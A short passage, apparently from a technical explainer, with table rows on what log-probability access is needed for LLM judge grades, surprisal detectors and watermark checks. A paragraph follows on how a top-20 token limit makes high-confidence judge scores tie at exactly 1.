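| Judge's weighted grade | The distribution over grades at one position | Usually |
| Reading times, sentence scoring, surprisal detectors | The probability of text that the user supplies | No |
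| Checking for a watermark of the kind above | The text and the secret key | Not needed |

For an aligned model, the top 20 tokens usually hold nearly all the probability, so the 20-token limit barely affects an average grade or an entropy. It can matter more for a ranking. If a judge gives YES so much probability that no form of NO appears among the top 20, Gulati and Wunder's formula gives a score of exactly 1. All such answers tie, so the program can't use their scores to choose which to check first.
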